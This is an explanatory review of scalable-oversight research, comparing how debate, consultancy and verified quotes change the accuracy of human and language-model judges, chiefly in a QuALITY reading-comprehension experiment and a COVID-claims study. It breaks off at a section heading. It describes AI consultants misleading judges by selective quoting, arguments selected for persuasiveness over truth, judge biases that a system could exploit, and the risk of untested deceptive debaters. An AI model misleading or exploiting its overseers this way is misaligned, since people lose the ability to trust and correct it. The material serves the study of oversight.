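# Do answer formats that help human judges also help language-model judges?

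## The question and how carry-over is measured

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult or too long for the supervisor to check directly. It arises because a standard way of training language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people score a model's answers and makes high-scoring answers more likely. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training produces models that merely sound truthful.

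In this literature, the judge is the person or model that decides whether an answer is right after seeing what an AI system presents. A weak judge has less information or less ability than the system. Researchers can create that weakness on purpose, for instance by giving a story to the AI system but not to the judge. This lets the researchers know the right answer when the judge does not.

One way to help a weak judge is to change the format of the answer being judged. Researchers test formats on people, language models or both, and often treat results for one kind of judge as evidence about the other. It is unsettled whether they should. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report that debate made people more accurate but gave most of their model judges no comparable gain.

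### The formats

Suppose a supply ship in a science-fiction story turns back two days short of a research station, and a judge who has not read the story must choose between two explanations for why the captain ordered the turn. The wrong answer is that fuel was running out, and the right answer is that she had discovered the station's distress call was fake. With only the question and the two answers, the judge can do little better than guess. The judge's accuracy under these conditions is the unaided baseline.

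An explanation is the simplest aid. The AI system picks the answer about the fake call and argues in its own words that the captain recognised an old recording and that the ship had refuelled the week before. The system could have made up these reasons, and the judge has no way to check.

With verified quotes, the system backs its answer with a line from the story, such as "I heard that same call nine years ago", and a program checks whether the line appears word for word in the text. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had a program label each quotation as verified or unverified and told judges to trust only the verified ones. A match shows that the words occur in the story, but the judge must still decide whether they answer the question.

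In consultancy, a single AI system argues for an answer assigned by the experimenter, and the judge may ask it questions before deciding. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. A consultant arguing for the fuel answer could quote a real line about empty tanks from an early chapter and leave out the refuelling. Michael and colleagues devised this format as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the judge hears from one expert it cannot trust and nobody contradicts that expert. Khan and colleagues run consultancy on both answers to every question and average the two accuracies, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%.

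In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge reads their arguments and picks a winner. If the debater arguing for the fuel answer quotes the passage about the empty tanks, its opponent can quote the one about the refuelling. Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate in 2018, hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. In Michael's and Khan's experiments, the debaters could also present verified quotes, so a judge's improvement over the unaided baseline reflects the quotes as well as the arguments. Comparing debate with consultancy, where the consultant can also quote, comes closer to isolating the opponent's effect.

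### Two uses for a model judge

Some researchers use model judges as stand-ins for people. The practical reason, according to Kim (2026) in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, is that expert ratings are expensive and hard to scale, while model ratings are quick and cheap. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use weak models in place of human supervisors of strong ones, partly because experiments without people run faster. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, explicitly describe their model judges as stand-ins. A stand-in is good to the extent that it predicts what people would decide, including their mistakes. Kim observes that researchers typically defend the substitution with little more than figures for agreement between people and models. Kim proposes having a model rate every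 item and people rate a subsample, with more of the human ratings going to the kinds of item where the model's ratings are less predictive.

Other systems use a model as the judge, with no person behind it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a small model decides between a generator and a critic, and its verdicts supply the reward that trains a stronger model on mathematics problems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether debate gives a weaker judge a better reward label than consultancy or the bare answer does. When a model replaces human judges in this way, only its accuracy matters, regardless of how people would have ruled on the same arguments.

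The same result can therefore be good for one use and bad for the other. Suppose debate raises a model judge's accuracy by 20 points and people's by 5. This helps an engineer who wants an automatic judge, but a researcher who used the model to forecast the human gain would overestimate it fourfold. If debate helps neither, the model's result matches the human one exactly, but the model is no better as a judge than before.

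### Four senses of carry-over

"The gain carries over" can mean at least four things. The gain may have the same sign for both kinds of judge, which is enough to decide whether a format is worth trying on people. It may have the same size, which matters to anyone weighing the benefit against the cost of running debates. The formats may rank in the same order for both, which matters to a researcher who uses models to pick the best of several formats and then gives it to people. Finally, both kinds of judge may be right on the same items. This is the most demanding sense in practice, and it matters most when verdicts are used for training, because a system in training can learn to exploit its particular judge's errors.

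Write A for accuracy. For either kind of judge,

gain = A(format) − A(comparison),

where the comparison is another format or the unaided baseline. The difference between the two judges' gains is

difference = gain(people) − gain(model),

and zero means that the sizes match. Equal gains in percentage points are not always equal achievements, however. A rise from 84% to 99% removes nearly all of a judge's errors, while a rise from 50% to 65% leaves most of them. The odds ratio allows for this:

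odds ratio = [A(format) / (1 − A(format))] ÷ [A(comparison) / (1 − A(comparison))].

A further measure asks how much of the possible improvement a format delivers:

share of the gap recovered = (A(format) − A(unaided)) / (A(full source) − A(unaided)).

The share adapts a fraction that Burns and colleagues introduced for a strong model trained on a weak model's labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the same formula. Their floor was the weak supervisor's performance, and their ceiling was the performance of the strong model trained on correct labels. For a judge, the floor is unaided accuracy and the ceiling is accuracy with access to the whole text. The share can be computed only when there is a source text, and it is very unstable when the ceiling is only slightly above the floor.

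These measures can disagree even on tidy data. The accuracies below are invented.

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 70% | 50% |
| With verified quotes | 80% | 72% |
| With debate | 85% | 68% |
| With the full source | 90% | 95% |
| Gain from debate over unaided | 15 points | 18 points |
| Odds ratio, debate against unaided | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Share of the gap recovered by debate | 75% | 40% |

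Debate helps both people and the model, so the sign of the effect carries over. The model gains slightly more in percentage points, but people gain more by odds ratio and almost twice as much as a share of the gap. The ranking of formats doesn't carry over, because people do best with debate and the model does best with quotes. A researcher who chose the format that works best for the model would lower people's accuracy by 5 points. Out of 100 debates, people are right on 85 and the model on 68, so the number both get right could be anywhere from 53 to 68. If their errors were independent, they would give the same verdict on about 63.

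Ratings of real texts show similar splits. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test of language models on executive decisions, a model judge's scores correlated strongly with people's, but the judge overrated the best systems and underrated the worst. Its scores could therefore be used to rank the systems but not to measure the distances between them. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports that model ratings broadly followed the direction of human ratings but differed in magnitude. With only five models to compare, even the strongest correlations were not statistically significant.

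Sampling error is a problem for all these measures, and it is worst for the difference between gains, which combines the noise of four accuracies. If each of the four accuracies for debate and unaided judging in the invented table came from 100 independent judgments, the 95% margin of error on the 3-point difference would be about 18 points either way. The difference itself also has to be tested, because a statistically significant gain for people and a non-significant one for models do not establish that the gains differ.

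The measured gain also depends on the baseline. A judge who scores 80% with debate, 75% unaided and 50% in consultancy has gained 5 points over the unaided baseline, or 30 over consultancy. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that consultancy is a weak baseline, because half the time the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer, and that the unaided baseline is also low when the judge lacks information the models have. They add that judge accuracy can reward credulity. Today's models mostly choose the right answer when free to choose, so a judge who believed everything they said would score well without providing any oversight.

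Their substitute, the agent score difference, is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives the true answer when an AI system argues for it, minus the logarithm of the probability the judge gives the false answer when a system argues for that. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. The measure amounts to judge accuracy for debates in which identical debaters present their arguments at the same time, but not for consultancy. The objection matters for carry-over because, if a lone consultant misleads models more easily than people, models will gain more from debate over consultancy even where debate leaves both judges equally accurate.

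### Why a gain may fail to carry over

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, offer a useful way to take a judge's errors apart. They analyse a person who questions a language model about a claim and checks its replies one at a time. A false claim can survive a check for two reasons. The check itself may miss the fault even when the person carries it out perfectly, which happens with probability at most q. Or the person may carry it out wrongly; correct execution has probability at least c. The person catches the false claim if the check is a telling one and the execution is correct, so the claim passes with probability at most

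1 − c(1 − q).

The running example is a conference schedule that a language model says has no conflicts. The organiser draws one of J requirements at random, such as that a certain speaker's two sessions do not overlap, and compares the entries with the records. If the schedule has a conflict, the organiser draws a violated requirement with probability at least 1/J, so q is 1 − 1/J. Misreading the times is a failure of execution and lowers c.

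Small differences in c add up over repeated checks. If q is 0.5, a careful judge with c at 0.9 passes a false claim at most 55% of the time on one check, and a careless judge with c at 0.6 at most 70%. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%, the careful judge must require six passed checks in a row and the careless one nine. Each extra check also gives a true claim another chance to fail. Assuming the language model always replies adequately, the guaranteed probability of accepting a true claim is 53% for the careful judge and about 1% for the careless one. These figures show how much two judges can differ on the same evidence, though they are worst-case floors and real judges may do much better.

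A model judge can differ from a person on either error rate. It does not get tired, so it may make a long series of dull comparisons more reliably, but it may also get wrong something a person sees at a glance. Where the judge chooses what to ask, a model may choose different checks than a person would and so face a different q. Zhang and colleagues note that model judges favour answers because of their position or length, or because the same model wrote them, and that an AI system could exploit this. They also ran simulations with a second language model as the checker, but state that these do not estimate how reliably people check.

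Going by the formula, a format that lowers q by giving the judge more telling evidence should help both human and model judges. A format that mainly raises c should help whichever kind of judge found the check hard. For example, cutting a long argument into short steps helps a tired human reader but may do nothing for a model.

Human and model judges can also have different starting points. Michael and colleagues drew their questions from public-domain stories and noted that GPT-4 had probably seen those stories in training. A model judge may remember a story that a person has never read, which raises its unaided baseline and shrinks the information gap. Kenton and colleagues suspect that training also gives models more practice at answering questions directly than at judging debates. Burns and colleagues caution that, in their own method, today's weak models may make different kinds of errors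 from those people will make when supervising far stronger systems.

### Kinds of evidence

Seven designs bear on carry-over. Roughly from the strongest to the weakest for this purpose, they are:

1. Studies in which people and models judge the same debates. These measure both gains on the same questions, and can show whether the two judges err on the same items.
2. Studies that give a model judge a persona or a set of beliefs and compare it with people. These can show whether such a description moves the model's verdicts towards the ones people reach.
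3. Debate studies with one kind of judge. Each supplies one of the two gains, and any comparison across studies mixes the effect of the judge with that of the questions and the debaters.
4. Studies that tune answers to convince a model judge and then show them to people. These test carry-over in one direction, with the complication that tuning can change what an answer says as well as its form.
5. Experiments that add or remove quotes, sources or explanations. These isolate the contribution of one part of a format, often for one kind of judge only.
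6. Experiments that change only length, polish, confident wording or a source label. These show how far a surface feature sways a judge, and so where errors may come from, without measuring a format's gain.
7. Ratings and preferences that people and models gave to the same texts. These show how often the two agree, frequently on questions with no single right answer and without any comparison between formats.

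## Reading-comprehension debates judged by both people and models

Khan and colleagues ran the first large experiment in which people and language models judged debates on the same questions. With debate, people were right 88% of the time and models 76%. Unaided, people scored 60% and models 48%, so debate added 28 points for both. Compared with consultancy, though, debate added 10 points for people and 22 for models, so using only model judges would have made the human gain look more than twice as large as it was.

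The experiment ran from November 2023 to January 2024, mostly on GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI superseded long ago. No published study appears to have repeated it with human judges and models from 2025 or 2026. It is still the closest thing to a direct measurement of whether formats that help human judges also help model judges when the judge cannot see the source text.

### The questions and the debates

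The questions come from QuALITY, a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension on long texts. Khan and colleagues used only its science-fiction stories, which have a median length of about 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of the stories date from the 1950s to the 1970s, so the human judges were unlikely to have read them. Because the stories are set in invented worlds, real-world knowledge gives little help in answering the questions.

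To find questions that were hard but not ambiguous, the researchers kept a question only if every annotator with unlimited reading time had answered it correctly and found it answerable and clear, and fewer than half of those with 45 seconds to look at the story had answered it correctly. QuALITY offers four answers to each question, and Khan and colleagues kept the right one and the wrong one that annotators had named as the best distractor. A plausible wrong answer also makes a concession less likely. Models trained to be honest often concede when they have to defend an obvious falsehood, which reveals the right answer to the judge.

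In each debate, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In each round, both wrote their arguments at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds. They were told to present their case in round one, criticise the opponent in round two and reply to criticism in round three. Consultancy also ran for three rounds. Debaters could write at most 150 words per argument and consultants 300, which capped both kinds of transcript at 900 words. The cap mattered because model judges favoured longer arguments.

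For each turn, a debater wrote 16 versions of its argument. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which had no access to the story, read each version beside a stock reply from the opponent and estimated how likely it was to pick the debater's answer. The version with the highest estimate went into the transcript. Consultants' arguments went through a similar selection. This procedure, called best-of-16 sampling, doesn't use the answer key, so it favors persuasive arguments whether or not the debater's answer is correct. It also selected arguments for their effect on GPT-4-Turbo, not for their effect on the people who then judged them.

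### The judges

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 fluent English speakers through an annotation company that vetted them for general reasoning, and paid them $35 an hour. In the first week, the recruits practised on 24 easier questions about magazine articles and saw the right answer after each verdict. In the second week, they judged 24 hard questions without feedback. The researchers then dropped the people who agreed least with the others or who wrote poor explanations, which left 21. They did not select for accuracy, because someone overseeing a superhuman system would have no answer key. They later found that ranking people by agreement gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy, so the selection favoured accurate judges anyway.

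The remaining judges spent an hour or two on an online exercise in calibrating their confidence. They then completed seven pilot experiments in five weeks, giving about 112 verdicts each. The main test had 47 questions and produced 953 verdicts across four conditions: debate and consultancy, each with either a finished transcript or live questioning by the judge. GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions in the finished consultancies. No judge saw the same story twice, and the system generated a new transcript for every verdict, so two judges with the same question and format read different transcripts.

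GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B served as the model judges. Each read every transcript twice, once with each answer order. Models retain nothing between debates, so the researchers could reuse questions. They compared the formats on the questions used to test human judges and again on a set of 400 questions.

### What debate added

The top four rows of this table are Khan and colleagues' figures, and the rest follows from them by arithmetic.

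| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 60% | 48% |
| With consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| With debate | 88% | 76% |
| With the full story | at least 89% | 92.5% |
| Gain from debate over unaided | 28 points | 28 points |
| Gain from debate over consultancy | 10 points | 22 points |
| Gain from consultancy over unaided | 18 points | 6 points |
| Odds ratio, debate against unaided | 4.9 | 3.4 |
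| Odds ratio, debate against consultancy | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Share of the gap recovered by consultancy | 45–62% | 13% |
| Share of the gap recovered by debate | 70–97% | 63% |

The results clearly carry over in two of the four senses. Debate helped both human and model judges whichever comparison one uses, and both did best with debate, next best with consultancy and worst unaided. A researcher who tested these formats only on models and then gave people the best one would have chosen correctly.

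With debate, human judges and the model judge both gained 28 points over the unaided baseline, but the breakdown differed. People gained 18 points from consultancy and another 10 when an opponent was added, while the model judge gained only 6 from consultancy and 22 from the opponent. The model result was therefore a poor predictor of how much the opponent helped people.

Debate raised the model's accuracy by 22 points over consultancy and people's by 10, partly because the model started lower. With consultancy, the model scored 54%, barely above the 50% it would have earned by always believing the consultant. People already scored 78%, so they would have needed a perfect score to gain 22 points. The gap between the judges is smaller when measured by odds ratio, at 2.1 for people and 2.7 for the model. It is smaller still when measured by the share of errors removed. Debate cut people's error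 rate from 22% to 12% and the model's from 46% to 24%, a little under half in both cases.

The same correction has the opposite effect when debate is compared with unaided judging. The gains for people and the model match in points, but the odds ratio is higher for people (4.9 against 3.4). Debate removed 70% of the errors people made unaided and 54% of the model's.

The share of the gap between guessing and reading the story that debate closed for human judges depends heavily on how accurate they would be with the story, and that ceiling is uncertain. Khan and colleagues did not give their human judges the stories, so they used 89%, the score of QuALITY's annotators on the dataset's hard questions with the text in front of them. They expect the true ceiling to be higher, because their experiment used only questions that every untimed annotator had answered correctly. With a ceiling of 89%,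 debate closed 97% of the gap for people, far more than the 63% it closed for the model. The human figure falls to 70%, close to the model's, if the ceiling is 100%.

The human unaided baseline has a similar weakness. It comes from a separate experiment, begun in January 2024, in which judges gave 480 verdicts without any transcript on 24 questions similar to the 47 in the main test. If those 24 were five points harder to guess than the main test's questions, the human gain would be 23 points and would no longer exactly match the model's. The number of verdicts also overstates the precision of the 60% baseline. Its 95% margin is about 4 points if all the verdicts are independent, but could approach 20 points if judges tended to get the same questions right and the same ones wrong.

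The human comparison of debate with consultancy is more reliable because both formats used the same 47 questions. Debate's advantage was statistically significant with finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and narrowly significant with live questioning (p = 0.048). Debate also beat consultancy in every pilot that included both. Across the experiments with GPT-4 debaters, people's accuracy with finished debates stayed between 86% and 92% as the prompts, word limits and selection methods changed. Accuracy was lower only when weaker models debated.

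For the model, a sample of 47 questions would leave a margin of error of roughly 19 points on either gain, and a sample of 400 would leave roughly 6. On the larger set, debate beat consultancy for every model judge, so the direction of the gain is not in doubt. Khan and colleagues do not test whether the human and model gains differ. The 12-point difference in the gains over consultancy could easily be noise with 47 questions, but would be less likely to be noise with 400.

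As the judging model became more capable, its accuracy clearly rose with debate but hardly changed with consultancy, so debate's advantage over consultancy grew. People judged more accurately than the models under every format, but debate's advantage was less than half as large for them, although extending the trend among models would predict a larger advantage for better judges.

One explanation is that the models deferred to a lone consultant more than people did. Selecting more persuasive consultants made GPT-4-Turbo less accurate, because it helped the wrong side more than the right one. More rounds of consultancy made the model more accurate, and Khan and colleagues suspect that the extra questioning reduced its deference. If so, debate's 22-point advantage over consultancy for the model reflects the correction of a weakness that people had in a milder form, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues'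 objection to consultancy as a baseline applies more strongly to the model than to people.

### Live questioning and extra rounds

In the human test, people were equally accurate whether they read finished debates or could question the debaters live. Khan and colleagues call this surprising. One might expect live questioning to help, because a judge could ask a debater for the passage the dispute depends on or point out that a claim has gone unanswered.

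On the set of 400 questions, model judges were less accurate when GPT-4-Turbo questioned the debaters between rounds than they were in ordinary debates. GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions even when another model gave the verdict, whereas human judges asked their own. The difference between human and model judges may therefore reflect how well GPT-4-Turbo asks questions as much as how well models use the replies. Either way, a developer who tested interactive debate on models would have rejected it as harmful, although its only drawback for human judges was the extra time it took.

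Only the model judges have results for different numbers of rounds, from debates of up to six rounds. GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate throughout, while GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round. The highest model accuracies came after one or two rounds. The researchers still chose three rounds, because a debater needs a second round to criticise and a third to defend itself.

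Longer debates might have made the weakest judge less accurate because they added text faster than evidence. In the human test, a common fault of debaters arguing for the right answer was repeating quotes. People never judged debates of other lengths, so we can't tell whether their accuracy would have fallen in longer debates, as GPT-3.5-Turbo's did, or held steady, as GPT-4-Turbo's did. After the fourth pilot, 16 of the 21 judges filled in a questionnaire. Seven of them thought that more than three rounds would be useful, and none said they usually made up their mind after the first. These answers are evidence of what the judges wanted, which may differ from what would have made them more accurate.

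### Position and confidence

Khan and colleagues measured how much the order of the answers affected each judge by comparing the judge's accuracy when the right answer came first and when it came second. Order affected GPT-3.5-Turbo the most under every format. When they had a transcript to read, people and GPT-4-Turbo showed small effects of similar size. Order affected people most when they judged unaided, which would be expected if people rely on the order of the options when they have no other information.

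Running each debate in both orders keeps position from inflating a model's average accuracy, but a model that always chose the first answer would still get exactly half of the paired runs right, however good the debate was. GPT-4-Base, the version of GPT-4 without training as an assistant, did always choose the first answer when the researchers tried to read its confidence in the answers. Position effects can therefore shrink a model's measured gain from debate, by an amount that depends on the model. For people, any position effect would lower their unaided accuracy, making the gain from debate look larger.

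The two kinds of judge also differed in calibration. People were underconfident with debates, meaning they were right more often than their stated confidence implied. GPT-4-Turbo, reading the same transcripts, was overconfident under every format. People were better calibrated with debate than with consultancy. GPT-4-Turbo's calibration improved somewhat with interactive debates, but the researchers attributed this to the human judge's questions in the transcript, which showed which way that person was leaning.

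Calibration matters because an overseer can set aside doubtful verdicts for a closer look. When the researchers kept only the human verdicts given with at least 75% confidence on finished debates, they retained 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. This implies that people were right on about 77% of the remaining questions, so their less confident verdicts were less accurate but still mostly right. The same filter helped less with GPT-4-Turbo, whose most confident verdicts were still not highly accurate, particularly with consultancy. The model tended to be less confident about debates where swapping the answers reversed its verdict. Even so, in 25% of cases it reversed its verdict and remained more than 98% confident.

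The comparison was not quite fair to the model. The human judges had practised calibration, and the interface capped their confidence at 95%. GPT-4-Turbo had neither the practice nor the cap. Its confidence was the probability it gave to each answer letter, which is different from a considered statement of how sure it was. The results justify distrusting that probability as a filter, but they don't establish that a model would be overconfident if someone asked it for a figure and gave it feedback.

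### Pooled votes

Combining several verdicts on a question helped both people and models, though by different amounts. Khan and colleagues pooled the four to eight human verdicts they had for each question under each format. They tried taking a simple majority, using the most confident verdict, and adding up the confidence behind each answer. Weighting by confidence worked best, raising accuracy with debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

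GPT-4-Turbo reasoned before giving each verdict, and its final answer was the majority of several verdicts sampled with some randomness. Using three verdicts raised its accuracy with debate by 4 percentage points and cut its errors by 19%, but using more than three brought no further improvement.

Those two figures imply a starting accuracy of about 79% and a pooled accuracy of about 83%. If the model's three votes had been independent, their majority would have been right about 89% of the time, so the model evidently repeats most of its errors from one vote to the next. A majority of three independent votes at the human judges' accuracy of 88% would be right 96% of the time, and the pooled human verdicts came close to that or exceeded it with more votes.

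Pooling the human verdicts on a question averages over both debaters and judges, because each verdict came from a different person and a different transcript. If the side arguing for the right answer quoted badly in one debate, it may have quoted well in the next. The researchers leave open how much of the benefit comes from averaging over debaters and how much from averaging over judges, so the benefit does not by itself show that people make more independent errors than models do. A fair comparison would require pooling a model's verdicts across the same set of transcripts.

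With consultancy, pooling helped people but not GPT-4-Turbo, whose accuracy fell by up to half a point. For people, the system had assigned the consultant's side at random for each verdict, so some of the pooled judges had heard the case for the right answer and others the case for the wrong one. Together, they had heard much of what a debate contains. If a consultancy misled GPT-4-Turbo, pooling its repeated verdicts on that consultancy would not correct the mistake.

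### Why people chose the wrong answer

People gave 161 wrong verdicts in the main test. They were wrong on 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. Khan and colleagues read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story for every one, and recorded the causes. A verdict could have more than one, so the columns add up to more than 100%. These were the main causes:

| Cause | Wrong consultancy verdicts | Wrong debate verdicts |
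|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get the key evidence out of a wrong consultant | 74% | – |
| Judge trusted a wrong consultant without plausible evidence | 14% | – |
| Judge misread the transcript or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |
| The side arguing for the right answer chose poor quotes | 13% | 67% |
| That side did not respond adequately to its opponent | – | 26% |
| Quotes could hardly show the right answer | 5% | 26% |
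| The right answer was only implicit in the story | 4% | 14% |

A consultant arguing for a wrong answer typically quoted real lines that seemed to support it and left out those that disproved it. Judges suspected that something was missing and asked for it, usually without success. They then could not tell an honest consultant who had nothing more to show from a dishonest one who was hiding a passage. When a debate misled human judges, the most likely reason was that the honest debater had failed to quote a passage disproving the wrong answer, even though the story often contained one.

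Inattentive reading led to wrong verdicts in about 3% of debates and 2.4% of consultancies, so debate left this kind of error roughly unchanged. It made up a larger share of the wrong verdicts in debates (25%, against 11% in consultancies) because debates produced fewer wrong verdicts overall. Debate replaced the failure to extract evidence, which affected about 16% of consultancies, with a dependence on the debater's choice of quotes, which affected about 8% of debates.

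If most human errors come from quotes missing from the transcript, a better debater should help people and models alike, because neither can see a missing quote. But the model judge was wrong on 24% of debates, twice as often as people. If both had judged the same debates, people would have been right on at least half of the debates the model got wrong, so those transcripts evidently held enough to reach the right answer. The model's errors on those debates must come from how it reads or weighs the evidence, and better quotes might not fix them.

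Khan and colleagues did not analyze the models' mistakes in a similar way or report how often human and model judges were right on the same items, although GPT-4-Turbo read the human judges' transcripts for the calibration analysis. With accuracies of 88% and 76%, both kinds of judge could have been right on anywhere from 64% to 76% of the debates. Item-by-item agreement, the most demanding sense of carry-over, therefore remains untested, even in the experiment best suited to testing it.

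### How far the result reaches

Later studies have used parts of the experiment's design. Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, repeated the reading-comprehension test with minimal computing power and without optimising the debaters for persuasion, and reports that debate can still be effective. That result is relevant to whether debate needs best-of-16 sampling, but much less relevant to how human and model judges compare. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) also uses QuALITY debates with the story hidden from the judge, but the judge is a model. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) and the experiment by Carro and colleagues include human judges, but their debates concern factual claims about the real world and don't depend on a text hidden from the judges.

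It makes a large difference whether the judge lacks a text that the debaters can read. Khan and colleagues had earlier tried debates in which GPT-4 was both debater and judge and everyone had the same information. On nine of ten standard question sets, the judge was less accurate after a debate than when it answered alone using the best of several methods. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Debate also brought no improvement when Claude 2 judged copies of GPT-4, which were more capable but not better informed. The researchers attribute this to the weaker judge's limited ability to deliberate. No people took part in these trials, so the results don't show whether debate would help human judges under the same conditions.

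Carro and colleagues found that debate without any hidden text helped human judges but mostly did not help model judges. They suggest that the models had probably seen the relevant facts in training and started with high accuracy, which left little room for improvement. In the QuALITY experiment, the model scored 48% on the bare questions with the story hidden. This is near chance, which indicates that any memory of the stories from training gave it no visible help. The equal gains of 28 points may therefore be partly due to the design, which started both kinds of judge near chance and then gave both the missing evidence. There is less reason to expect equal gains when models start out knowing more than people.

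A gap in reasoning ability matters more for supervising advanced systems than a hidden text does, because a future system may reason better than its judge about material that both can read. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) raises this objection to its own use of the same set-up, and notes that Kenton and colleagues found similar results on reading comprehension but could not replicate them on other kinds of task. Stories also suit debate unusually well, because a program can check quotations against the source. Model judges did worse when debaters could not quote the story, and Khan and colleagues expect that without checkable evidence a debater could invent an alternative story. A dispute over a scientific claim may depend on a large literature, or on knowledge that no short quotation can convey.

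The debaters also limit how widely the result applies. Their training had inclined them towards honesty, and in early trials they tended to concede when assigned the wrong answer. The researchers reduced this with careful prompts and plausible distractors, but say it's unclear whether debate would work with models that try to deceive. Deceptive debaters might affect human and model judges differently, since the two are susceptible to different kinds of persuasion.

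Before the main test began, the human judges had passed a selection process that tracked their accuracy, practised with feedback and given more than a hundred verdicts, while the models had only a prompt. Practice may account for some of the 12-point human lead with debate. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy rose by about 6 points when the researchers gave it up to four worked examples, and fine-tuning on correct answers helped the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. With untrained people and a well-prepared model, the gap might be much smaller or even reversed.

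## Debates on disputed claims, and model judges made to resemble people

People often already have beliefs about disputed real-world claims, but they are unlikely to have any about a science-fiction story they have never read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people and GPT-4o judged claims about COVID-19 with almost equal accuracy after a debate (70.1% and 69.8%), but gave opposite verdicts in about a third of cases. Telling GPT-4o to adopt the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs raised its accuracy to 78.5% but did not bring its verdicts after debates closer to theirs.

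### The claims and the human judges

The researchers took 121 claims from CheckCOVID, a collection of statements that experts had checked against journal articles and labelled true or false. One claim is that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Another is that hydroxychloroquine consistently improves the prognosis of hospital patients. GPT-4o screened the collection for claims that could plausibly be true or false and whose truth did not depend on the date, and the researchers made the final selection by hand.

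They recruited judges in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. From 650 people who completed a survey, they chose 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought the virus was man-made and doubted vaccines and masks. In each session, the judge first judged a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then went through three rounds with either one GPT-4o consultant or two GPT-4o debaters, asking questions during the rounds, and gave a final verdict.

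Debaters and consultants could cite web pages that the judge did not see. The researchers included misinformation among these sources so that the wrong side had something to cite. GPT-4o expanded the search snippets into longer passages. Highlighted evidence in an argument came with a link but could be a paraphrase, so it offered less assurance than a verified quote.

All 68 people first judged consultancies, in 448 sessions. The researchers then picked 51 of them for thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning, and these 51 judged 448 debates. The debate judges were therefore both selected and practised. Their answers before the debates were only slightly more accurate than the answers given before the consultancies (63.2% against 61.4%), so they did not know much more about COVID-19. But they may have been better at weighing arguments, which would make debate look better than it is.

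### How the two formats changed people's answers

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | +6.9 points |
| Consultancy, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% | −1.4 points |
| Debate, mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | +6.9 points |
| Consultancy, mainstream | 63.4% | 55.9% | −7.5 points |
| Debate, sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | +7.0 points |
| Consultancy, sceptical | 59.3% | 64.3% | +5.0 points |

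People's final accuracy was about 10 points higher with debate than with consultancy (p < 0.01), or 8 points higher after adjusting for differences in starting accuracy. The advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges (p < 0.01) and a non-significant 4.7 points for sceptics (p = 0.2). A caption in the paper gives p < 0.01 for the sceptics too, but a 4.7-point difference is too small to be that significant with about 220 sessions on each side.

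Debate improved on judges' first answers by the same 7 points among people with mainstream beliefs and among sceptics. The two groups differed in how they responded to a lone consultant, who made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics slightly more accurate. That difference is uncertain, because a test of whether debate's advantage over consultancy depended on prior belief gave an odds ratio of 1.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.87 to 2.74 (p = 0.13).

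Debate helped mainstream judges mainly by keeping them from abandoning right answers. They abandoned a right answer in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates, and corrected a wrong answer in about 15% of sessions in both formats. Across both groups of judges, those who began with a right answer gave it up less often after a debate than after a consultancy, whether or not they had been confident at the start. Among those with little confidence, 41% gave it up after a consultancy and 12% after a debate. Among those who began confident, the figures were 27% and 13%.

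One of the published transcripts shows how a consultant could do this. A sceptical judge began with 75% confidence in the correct view, that studies had shown air conditioning carried droplets containing the virus. The consultant mentioned an outbreak in a restaurant in Guangzhou and blamed the direction of the airflow rather than the air conditioning. The judge asked whether air conditioners recirculate air, got much the same reply, and ended 100% confident that the claim was false. In a debate, an opponent could have pointed out that the air conditioning produced the airflow.

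When judges' first answer was right and the consultant argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges kept their answer in 39.5% of sessions and sceptics in 60.9%. These figures come from only 76 and 64 sessions, respectively. Perhaps people who distrust official advice also distrust a fluent AI adviser, but the study did not test this.

Consultancy also made people worse at judging how sure to be. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a judge who always said 50% would score 0.25. People's score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 over a debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 over a consultancy. They were overconfident after both, whereas the human judges in Khan and colleagues' study, who had trained in calibration, were underconfident about debates.

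### The model judges

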